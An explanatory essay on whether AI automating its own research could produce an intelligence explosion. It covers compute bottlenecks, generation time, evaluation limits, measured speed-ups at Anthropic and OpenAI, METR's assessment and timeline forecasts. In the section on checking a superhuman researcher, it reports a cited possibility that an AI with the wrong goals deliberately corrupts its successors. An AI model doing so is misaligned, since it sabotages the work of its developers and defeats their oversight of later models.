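The 1 is their estimate of the returns to research, and the 6.5 is how strongly capability responds to better algorithms. For the loop to sustain itself, each one-point gain in capability therefore has to raise research effort by more than about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met this condition if switching to the newer model had made its research effort 15% larger. Based on reports of how much AI helps engineers, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the increase was about 9%, and they think even that is probably too high. They think the figure has been rising, so the loop could become self-sustaining later.

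### Could a shortage of compute stop the loop?

Most new ideas in AI need testing, which takes compute. If the number of AI researchers grew a thousandfold while the supply of chips stayed the same, many of them might have nothing to run their experiments on.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far extra thinking can replace extra experiments. They assumed that research effort depends on compute $K$ and labour $L$ as follows:

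$$F = \left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma)L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the weight on compute, and $\sigma$ measures how easily compute and labour can replace each other, rather than how easily one task can replace another. Suppose compute and labour have equal weight, and labour grows 100-fold while compute stays fixed. If $\sigma$ is 2, research effort grows about 30-fold. If $\sigma$ is 0.5, it only about doubles, and even infinite labour couldn't raise it past double.

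When $\sigma$ is above 1, the condition for an explosion is $r > 1$, as in the standard model. When $\sigma$ is below 1, fixed compute eventually limits research effort, so acceleration can continue only if ideas get *easier* to find as technology advances. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, because a fixed team of humans could then produce an explosion without AI doing any of the research.

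To estimate $\sigma$, they collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their two versions of the calculation gave opposite answers. In one, $\sigma$ was 2.58, which would mean that labour can easily replace compute. In the other, it was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a $\sigma$ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

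The difference comes from what counts as a unit of compute. In the version that gave 2.58, the unit is one arithmetic operation. Operations became much cheaper compared with researchers' wages, and companies bought so many more of them that wages became a smaller share of spending. We would expect this if companies could easily replace people with compute.

The other version counts experiments close to the size of the largest current models. If an operation becomes ten times cheaper but the largest model needs 100 times as many operations, a full-size experiment costs ten times as much. The price of such experiments rose faster than wages, yet companies spent a growing share of their money on compute, which suggests that they couldn't do without it.

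The data are too weak to decide between the two. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They also had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third as large as training compute. Epoch AI later estimated that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to work other than final training runs. The wrong ratio wouldn't change the estimates of $\sigma$ if the true ratio had stayed constant. But if the true ratio changed over time, the estimate based on large experiments could be badly wrong.

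In reply to the compute objection, Eth and Davidson argue that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. This argument holds if researchers can learn what they need from models of a fixed size. It is weaker if they need to test each idea on models close to the frontier, because better algorithms improve the frontier models too, and a full-size experiment still takes the same share of the company's chips.

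AI could reduce the problem by learning more from small experiments. If researchers can reliably predict a large model's performance from a model a thousandth of its size, they can run a thousand small tests with the compute needed for one full-size test. An AI that could predict it just as reliably from a model a ten-thousandth of the size could run ten thousand. However, small experiments are likely to miss improvements that help only at large scale.

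Fixed training compute may also limit the benefit of ideas after researchers find them. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example, in which capability is

$$\min(A, T) \times T$$

where $T$ is training compute. With $T$ fixed at 100, raising $A$ from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising $A$ further achieves nothing until the company gets more chips. Real algorithms probably aren't this dependent on scale. But past estimates of $r$ come from years when training runs were growing rapidly, so they may overstate the progress that AI researchers could make with a fixed supply of chips.

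The supply of chips would probably not stay fixed, because AI could design better chips, help build more factories and earn money to buy more hardware. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates a probability of about 50% that software improvements alone could sustain acceleration, 65% for improvements in chip technology alone and 80% for increased chip production alone. These figures are judgements about whether each feedback loop would accelerate, not how soon. A loop that includes building a factory will take much longer than one that only changes software.

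The loops can also reinforce one another. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research fields that each make the others more productive, in an economy where higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other fields produces a singularity within six years. So even if software alone falls short of the threshold, a small amount of automation elsewhere could be enough. But six years is slower than what most people mean by a fast takeoff.

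Coordination could become a limit even with plenty of chips. The standard model assumes that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same factor however many there already are. If Trammell is right that only a limited number can work usefully at once, the outcome depends on how fast the tools for dividing and coordinating research improve. The standard result still holds if these tools improve at least as fast as the research workforce grows. If they improve more slowly, the explosion could be delayed, or automation could raise the growth rate without making it keep rising. Nobody has measured how fast these tools improve. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same research problem and a fixed amount of time to see when extra agents stop helping.

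### How quickly can AI produce its successor?

AI researchers have to find an improvement, test it and often train a new model before they benefit from it. The standard model ignores this delay and treats improvement as continuous, with each tiny gain in efficiency immediately helping to produce the next. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the delay the generation time, and shows that it changes which kinds of growth are possible.

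The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave a simple example in 1985. Suppose that AI does all the work of making computers faster, and that the first doubling of speed takes two years. The AI researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next takes half a year, and so on. The total is

$$2 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots = 4 \text{ years}$$

Computers would become infinitely fast after four years only if each round could be shorter than the last, with no lower limit. Suppose instead that a new generation of chips always takes at least three months to design and make. The doublings then take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 3 months. After four years, computers are 32 times as fast, and they keep doubling every three months, so growth remains fast but its rate stops rising.

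An AI's ability can reach infinity in a finite time only if the AI completes infinitely many rounds of self-improvement in that time, so larger improvements in each round can't replace shorter rounds. Suppose each round takes a year and squares the AI's ability, starting from 10. Its ability reaches $10^{16}$ after four years, which is far faster than exponential growth, but it is still finite after any finite number of years. Even rounds that shrink towards zero length may not be enough. For example, rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on shrink too slowly, because their total length grows without limit.

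No real process will reach infinity, but generation time also affects the finite part of the curve. In the earlier example with $p = 1.2$, the tenth doubling takes about five weeks, while today's largest training runs probably take three or four months. To match that pace, a company would need much shorter runs, larger gains from each run, or improvements that don't require training a new model.

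Eth and Davidson expect more efficient algorithms to shorten training. If a company needs a tenth as much compute to train a model of a given ability, it can finish in a tenth of the time on the same chips. But if it uses the whole gain to save time, the new model will be no more capable than the last one, so it has to divide each gain between faster training and a more capable model.

Some self-improvement loops can already take only seconds, such as an AI rewriting the software that manages its prompts and tools, while others, such as designing a new generation of chipmaking machines, can take decades. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that the shortest loops probably could not drive an explosion alone, because they change only a small part of the system and would soon run out of improvements. The slower loops all seem to take some minimum time.

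A likely course for an intelligence explosion is therefore acceleration as AI replaces slow human work, then rapid exponential growth at a pace set by machines, then a slowdown. The slowdown could come from the limits of intelligence itself, or much earlier from shortages of training data or the limits of current hardware or neural networks. Genewein and colleagues also expect an S-shaped curve and say nobody knows when the slowdown would start.

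### Why measurements can't settle the question

Even perfect measurements of the loop today couldn't show whether it would lead to a singularity. If $dA/dt = f(A)$, the time needed to reach infinity from a starting level $A_0$ is

$$t^* = \int_{A_0}^{\infty} \frac{dA}{f(A)}$$

Whether this total is finite depends on $f(A)$ at levels that no AI has reached. A loop could have $r$ above 1 now and below 1 later, or the reverse. Extending the present trend means assuming that the equation keeps the same form.

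An accelerating growth rate doesn't prove that a singularity is coming either. Suppose AI efficiency grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If that pattern continued, efficiency would rise about 310-fold in a year, but it would still be finite at every date.

Measuring $r$ is still useful, because a value well above 1 would be some evidence for continued acceleration and a value well below 1 would be some evidence against it. But the estimates of $r$ are so close to 1, and so uncertain, that they show little more than that both outcomes are possible. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* recommends that companies also report their generation times and that researchers track how far these could fall.

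### Who checks the superhuman researcher?

A self-improvement loop needs a way to tell which changes are improvements. This is easy in chess, where the better program wins more games. It is also fairly easy to measure whether a change makes code run faster or lowers a model's pretraining loss. It is much harder to tell whether a new model has better judgement, especially if its judgement is already better than that of the people evaluating it.

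An example with invented numbers shows how unreliable tests could slow the loop. Suppose AI researchers propose 1,000 changes, of which 100 are real improvements, and a test accepts 90% of the real improvements and 10% of the rest. The company adopts 90 good changes and 90 useless or harmful ones. If ideas then get harder to find, and only ten of the next 1,000 proposals are real improvements, the same test accepts nine good changes and 99 bad ones. The share of accepted changes that are real improvements falls from half to about 8%, even though the test's error rates haven't changed.

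The company could run longer tests, or try each change in a full-size model, but that would use more compute and make each generation take longer. If people had to check every result, the loop could run no faster than they checked, however fast the AI researchers worked.

AI could help build better tests, but somebody would have to know that those tests were sound. METR found that none of the evaluations AI models designed for it in 2026 were useful. Mistakes could also accumulate, since each generation of AI helps train and judge the next. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* raises a worse possibility, in which a single AI with the wrong goals deliberately corrupts all its successors.

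Checking a result is often easier than producing it, which is a reason for optimism about continued acceleration. Proof-checking software can confirm a proof that no person could have found, and a company can confirm that a new training method is cheaper without understanding why it works. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect AI to speed up research most where results are easy to check, such as in making models more efficient, and less in designing new architectures.

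The result could be a narrow explosion, in which AI rapidly gets better at mathematics, programming and making AI more efficient, while other abilities improve slowly. Even unlimited efficiency might not produce good judgement if developers had no reliable way to score it. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow system might still discover a much more efficient learning method, which could extend the rapid progress to other abilities.

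### Fast progress without continued acceleration

The takeoff claim doesn't require AI progress to keep accelerating. If AI made research ten times as fast and the speed-up never grew, each year would still bring as much progress as a decade of research at the human pace.

Progress could slow steadily and still be very fast at first. Eth and Davidson estimate that efficiency doubles every six months, and at that rate ten doublings take five years. If automation made the next doubling ten times as fast, it would take 18 days. If $p$ is 0.8, each later doubling takes about 15% longer than the one before. The tenth then takes two months, but all ten together take only about a year. The size of the initial speed-up can therefore matter as much as whether $r$ is above or below 1.

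## How much is AI already speeding up AI research?

AI is already speeding up AI research, but the size of the effect depends on whether we measure the code AI writes, the research tasks it completes, the research each researcher gets done, or the pace at which models improve. These measures are easy to confuse, but a large gain in AI-written code can produce only a small gain in the pace of model improvement. Writing code faster doesn't shorten the rest of a researcher's job, and a faster researcher still has to wait for experiments to run.

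### Code

In early 2025, METR ran a trial with experienced open-source developers that randomly assigned whether they could use AI tools on each task. The developers took about 20% longer on average when they could use AI, yet they believed it had made them about 20% faster. METR researcher Kwa (2026) reports that the ten developers who did tasks both with and without AI wrote somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as much code per task with it, even though AI slowed down the work in the trial overall.

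That result is now out of date. The developers used models from around the time of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and part of the slowdown came from their inexperience with AI. In a later METR survey, engineers and researchers reported an average gain of around twofold. By then developers were so unwilling to work without AI that METR couldn't run another randomised trial. Their unwillingness suggests the tools had become much more useful, but it also means nearly all the later evidence lacks a control group.

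According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, its engineers each contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Anthropic called this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because counting lines doesn't account for their quality. For the third quarter, Anthropic reported more than 45 times the 2024 level in a securities filing, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026).

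Some of the extra code does little for research. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool for drawing the dependencies between a project's tasks, and a complete reworking of a project's statistics for one check. Nobody would have written these by hand. They may still be worth having when they take almost no effort, but a thousand lines of such code are worth much less than a thousand lines that implement a new training method.

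### Research tasks

Completed tasks are a closer measure of research, because somebody wanted each one done. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided in October 2026, up from 23% in March, but results varied widely by type of task. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of tasks writing inference code, the software that runs finished models, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026).

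OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) shows that people were still steering the agents. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out the cases the classifier couldn't decide. If those cases failed more often than the rest, the published success rates are too high.

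According to the same report, by mid-August agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Researchers were also running more experiments each than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, though they had much more compute as well. Several teams held office hours to help colleagues fix failing experiments, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding them. Agents had evidently removed a source of delay, but OpenAI warned that the overall pace of progress probably wouldn't rise as fast as these measures, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more and more of researchers' time.

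Anthropic tried to measure automation across all its research and development, using an index proposed in its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. Claude then investigated how people did each kind of work, and a separate Claude model rated that work on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

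By this measure, Claude led about 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Leading a task means doing most of it from a high-level instruction while people supervise. Over 90% of the work involved at least close collaboration with Claude, but Claude did none of it fully autonomously. Claude, Anthropic's own model, also supplied the ratings, so a consistent bias could affect every figure. Such a bias is less likely to explain the rise since February, unless Claude's rating standards also changed.

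We can't convert the 26% directly into a speed-up. Suppose that every category took up equal time, that AI did its 26% instantly, and that it gave no help with the rest. Research would then be

$$\frac{1}{1-0.26} \approx 1.35$$

times as fast. The true effect could be larger, since Claude helps with nearly all of the remaining work, or smaller, since people still have to supervise what it leads.

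Neither company's figures show whether AI is good at deciding what to try next. Jaffe and Sherburn tested that more directly in *TasteVal* (October 2026), with eight open-ended AI research tasks. Models and human experts chose and designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, but the same coding agent ran all the experiments, which separates judgement about experiments from programming skill. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute as the best of 24 recruited experts on each task. The models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

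An AI that needs less than half the compute to learn the same thing from its experiments would partly relieve the compute shortage that might otherwise slow self-improvement. But eight tasks are a small sample, and participants worked on problems they were given, so the test didn't measure the separate skill of choosing a problem that deserves a year of work.

### Research per researcher

Kwa worked out what a known increase in code implies about a researcher's total output. If a researcher used to spend a share $\beta$ of the working day on code, and code output rises by a factor $M$, the simplest economic model gives

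$$U = M^{\beta}$$

where $U$ is the gain in research per researcher. If $\beta$ is one half and $M$ is 8, $U$ is about 2.8. The formula assumes that AI doesn't help with anything except code, and that researchers divide their time sensibly.

The answer could also depend on $\sigma$, which here measures how easily extra code can make up for less of everything else, such as thinking and writing. Kwa found that $\sigma$ hardly matters when code output has grown eightfold, because two effects almost cancel. If code is a poor substitute for other work, AI must have made coding extremely fast to produce that much code, which frees a lot of time. If code is a good substitute, researchers must be spending more of the day on it, so AI needs to have made them only four or five times as fast at coding.

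They stop cancelling at 45-fold, as the same formulas show.

| Value of $\sigma$ | Gain per researcher if code rises 8× | Gain per researcher if code rises 45× |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.75× | 3.7× |
| 1 | 2.83× | 6.7× |
| 2 | 2.91× | 12.2× |

So the newer figure for code, though much more dramatic, is less informative about research. Both columns are also calculated as if a line of code were worth as much as before. Kwa assumed instead that AI writes 1.83 times as much code for the same purpose and helps less with the most important code. On those assumptions, the eightfold rise implied a gain of only 1.84 to 2.08. His overall estimate for mid-2026 was about 2.5, and he notes that colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions.

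Researchers report much larger gains. In a March 2026 Anthropic survey, the median answer was that AI had increased output fourfold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets a fourfold gain to mean that Anthropic would be as well off without AI if each technical employee could fit four hours of work, including meetings, thinking and writing, into every hour. The writer considered a gain that large very unlikely.

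In its review of the risk report Anthropic published in February, METR (2026) also found an earlier survey to be weak evidence because of its small sample, its framing and its coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a no. Participants in the 2025 trial were wrong about whether AI was helping at all, which is another reason for caution.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

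How fast models improve matters most for takeoff, and the best evidence about it comes from inside Anthropic. METR investigated the company between 12 August and 29 October 2026 and published its findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, and figures on compute and staffing. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR also saw staff surveys and interviewed about 15 employees. The unreleased models mattered because companies use their best models internally before customers can, and some never go on sale. METR didn't ask to try these models itself, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests for data.

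METR kept control of its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help competitors go faster. METR could disclose that information had been removed and whether a conclusion depended on it. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, quotes METR's admission that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

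Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, where scores rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before.

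| Source of uncertainty | Estimated speed-up |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9× |
| Errors in each model's score | 1.5–2.8× |
| Other assumptions about how hard the benchmark tasks are | 1.1–2.9× |
| Models from other companies included | 1.4× |

METR found that most of the alternative assumptions about difficulty fitted the data roughly equally well, so the index alone can't rule out that the speed-up is too small to matter much. The team's confidence in a figure near two came partly from evidence that outsiders can't examine. Anthropic's estimate was similar. Its public risk report in August put the speed-up below two, while the private version gave a central estimate just under two and noted that the true figure might be higher.

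METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up. It thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the speed-up by October 2026. If that is right, AI contributed about 0.7 of the rise from 1 to 1.9, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. The 80% is a subjective guess, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on it.

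The interviews suggest how AI could have had this effect. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more. But another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up. In informal Slack polls, where staff voted with emoji, they estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

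The assessment found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding. Outsiders would most need to check that analysis, because the models of self-improvement depend heavily on whether compute becomes a bottleneck.

### Why a doubling might require a tenfold gain in labour

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains how a twofold speed-up in model improvement and a twelvefold speed-up for researchers could both be roughly right. Models improve through better methods and more training compute. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, better methods have to supply all of the acceleration.

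Suppose that methods used to contribute $a$ to each year's progress and compute $c$. To double the total while $c$ stays the same, the contribution from methods has to multiply by

$$\frac{2(a+c)-c}{a} = 2 + \frac{c}{a}$$

This is 3 if methods and compute used to contribute equally, and 2.5 if methods contributed twice as much. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because some of the speed-up may have other causes.

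Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and compute for experiments is growing no faster than before, the labour needed rises with the square of the speedup, so making progress two to three times faster takes four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so AI's contribution has to keep growing to hold the new pace. Cotra's final estimate is that AI now helps Anthropic as much as making every researcher about ten times faster would.

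Kwa's note contains a lower figure, based on a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which research speeds up by

$$(\text{labour})^{0.55} \times (\text{compute})^{0.45}$$

By that formula, labour only has to speed up 3.5 times for research to go twice as fast with the same compute. The formula describes the speed of research, whereas Cotra starts from the improvement in models, which comes partly from training compute that AI hasn't accelerated. The staff's answer of 12 is close to Cotra's estimate, but this is weak confirmation because one figure comes from emoji votes and the other from multiplying several rough assumptions.

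Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is met when the company's progress is twice as fast as its best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, while Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the mid-July models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold, though it agreed that they posed little risk of catastrophe.

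### One-off or self-reinforcing?

Progress can double in speed without an intelligence explosion. The table uses invented numbers to show four possible paths for a capability index. In each, progress doubles from 8 points per half-year to 16.

| What happened | Points gained in the next four half-years | Years to gain 64 points |
|---|---|---|
| One unusually large model | 16, 8, 8, 8 | 3.5 |
| A fixed increase in research labour | 16, 13, 11, 10 | about 2.8 |
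| A lasting change in methods | 16, 16, 16, 16 | 2.0 |
| AI keeps speeding up its own development | 16, 20, 25, 31 | about 1.5 |

At the old pace, 64 points would have taken four years. After half a year, nobody could tell the four cases apart by their scores. After a year, errors in the scores could still hide the difference between the last two.

The second row follows from ideas getting harder to find. If AI made researchers ten times as fast and then stopped improving, they would use up the easier ideas sooner, and progress would gradually slow towards its old rate. So if the pace stayed at exactly double for several years, it would look like a one-off change on the chart, even though AI might be contributing more each year.

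The first row describes a worry about Claude Mythos, which may have been larger than Anthropic's earlier models. The commenter dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform* to allow for a one-time jump when Mythos arrived. A jump alone didn't fit the later models, but a jump followed by progress at 1.63 times the old pace fitted quite well. That reading implies a lasting acceleration, but a smaller one than 1.9 times.

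The third row is closest to the view of nostalgebraist, who suspects that reinforcement learning sped up OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic about a year later. AI agents weren't good enough in 2024 for anyone to credit them with OpenAI's gain. Each company also sped up only once, by about the same amount. If AI agents had doubled the pace again in 2025, the frontier should now be moving four times as fast as it did before the first speedup. METR's own figure falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included, which fits this view because the baseline would then include OpenAI's earlier speedup.

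METR's estimate that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up contradicts nostalgebraist's explanation, but Anthropic removed METR's reasons for the estimate. Outsiders could test the two views as more results arrive. If late adoption of reinforcement learning was the main cause, Anthropic's pace should stay near twice its old level or fall. If AI research assistance was the main cause and is self-reinforcing, the pace should rise again as better models take over more of the work, without a matching increase in the growth of compute.

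### Naam's case against an explosion

In September, before METR published its assessment, the futurist Naam (2026) argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that AI contributes to its own development, but too weakly to cause runaway progress. He calculates that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times as strong just to sustain itself. He expects progress to be extremely fast compared with almost any other technology, but without a sudden explosion.

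Naam argues that real research is harder than benchmark tasks, so large gains in scores and token use lead to much smaller gains in research. He adds that steady progress has required exponentially growing resources and that ideas keep getting harder to find, so better AI may be needed just to maintain the present pace. He found no sign of runaway acceleration in the data available to him. He acknowledges, however, that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be the next to do so.

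The argument about resources depends partly on how progress is plotted. Each additional point on a capability index requires multiplying compute by roughly the same factor, so a plot of the index against raw compute or spending will show diminishing returns even if nothing has gone wrong. Steady growth on the index can also accompany exponential growth on another measure. Epoch AI found that the best score has risen by a steady 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, and over the same period the length of tasks AI can complete grew exponentially.

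This objection weakens the claim that progress is slowing, but an intelligence explosion should bend even the index's trend upward. Naam was right to look for a bend, and the frontier as a whole hadn't shown one since 2024. METR may have found one at Anthropic, though it depends largely on models that outsiders couldn't see. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models can still argue that Mythos was a single jump and the pace hasn't changed.

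Changing the axes also doesn't make a weak feedback loop stronger. The loop's strength is the increase in research effort from one more index point, multiplied by the number of points that a given increase in effort produces. If each old point became two, the first number would halve and the second would double, leaving the product unchanged. Naam's argument therefore depends on whether his values for these two numbers are right.

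Other estimates put the loop closer to the threshold. In figures from Cunningham and colleagues, each index point adds at most about 9% to research effort, and the threshold is 15%. On those figures, the loop would need to be roughly 1.7 times as strong to cross it, rather than five to ten times.

Cotra's estimate leads to a similar conclusion, even though Cotra is much more worried about an explosion than Naam. In dprkay's version of METR's chart, Anthropic's models have been gaining about 29 points a year. If researchers went from no help to a tenfold speed-up over 29 points, each point made them about 8% faster, since $1.08^{29}$ is about 9. That assumption is generous, because AI was already helping at the start of the year, and total research effort rises less than researchers' speed when experiments are scarce. Anthropic's index may also use slightly different units from the index Cunningham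 and colleagues had in mind. Even a very large gain for researchers may not yet be enough for self-sustaining acceleration, though AI's contribution per point could rise as it takes over the remaining human tasks.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, draws the same distinction. He regards the assessment as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress would then accelerate until it reached superintelligence. A modest rise in capability produced a surprisingly large gain in research labour, and a shortage of compute didn't prevent that extra labour from doubling the pace of progress. This is evidence against the view of some economists that compute would limit progress from the start, but compute could still become the limit at four or ten times the old pace.

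### From a speed-up to a date

In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland made a similar change.

In the group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), all the authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the author who expected it soonest gave only a 50% chance of it happening before 2029. Their estimates of the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 range from 35% to 65%.

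Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one company's research. If closing the gap between today's AI and an automated researcher would have taken four years at the old pace, it takes two years at a constant doubled pace, and only about 15 months if the pace starts at double and doubles again each year. A measured speed-up therefore brings forward the expected date of an automated researcher, both because progress is already faster and because it may get faster still. It also suggests that the gap was smaller than people thought, since AI that can already double the pace of progress must be fairly close to doing the whole job.

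Others extrapolate the share of research that AI leads. According to Mowshowitz, the writer Benjamin Todd extended Anthropic's figures and projected that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and could be close to automating all of it by the end of that year. The dates depend on which curve is used: if the share was 1% in February and 26% in August, a straight line reaches 95% in about January 2028, while an S-shaped curve through the same points reaches it in March 2027. Both projections assume that the last tasks will be no harder to automate than the curve implies, and people would still be supervising at 95%.

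Some forecasts are slower. The newsletter Natural 20 reported soon after the release of Claude Opus 4.6 that a METR model projected the automation of 99% of AI research and development tasks by 2032. OpenAI said in September that it already had an automated "research intern", and it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Ege Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but his forecast covers far more than AI research.

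The 2032 projection came before METR's assessment, so it does not take the new evidence into account. Even well-informed people had expected less acceleration. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. If the true speed-up is about twofold and AI caused most of it, forecasts that AI research will be automated in the early 2030s look too late. But the newer forecasts of earlier dates rely heavily on one company's models, a baseline that may have been unusually slow, and a judgement about what caused the acceleration, based on evidence that remains secret. If most of Anthropic's acceleration turns out to have come from reinforcement learning, the forecasts for 2027 will lose much of their support.
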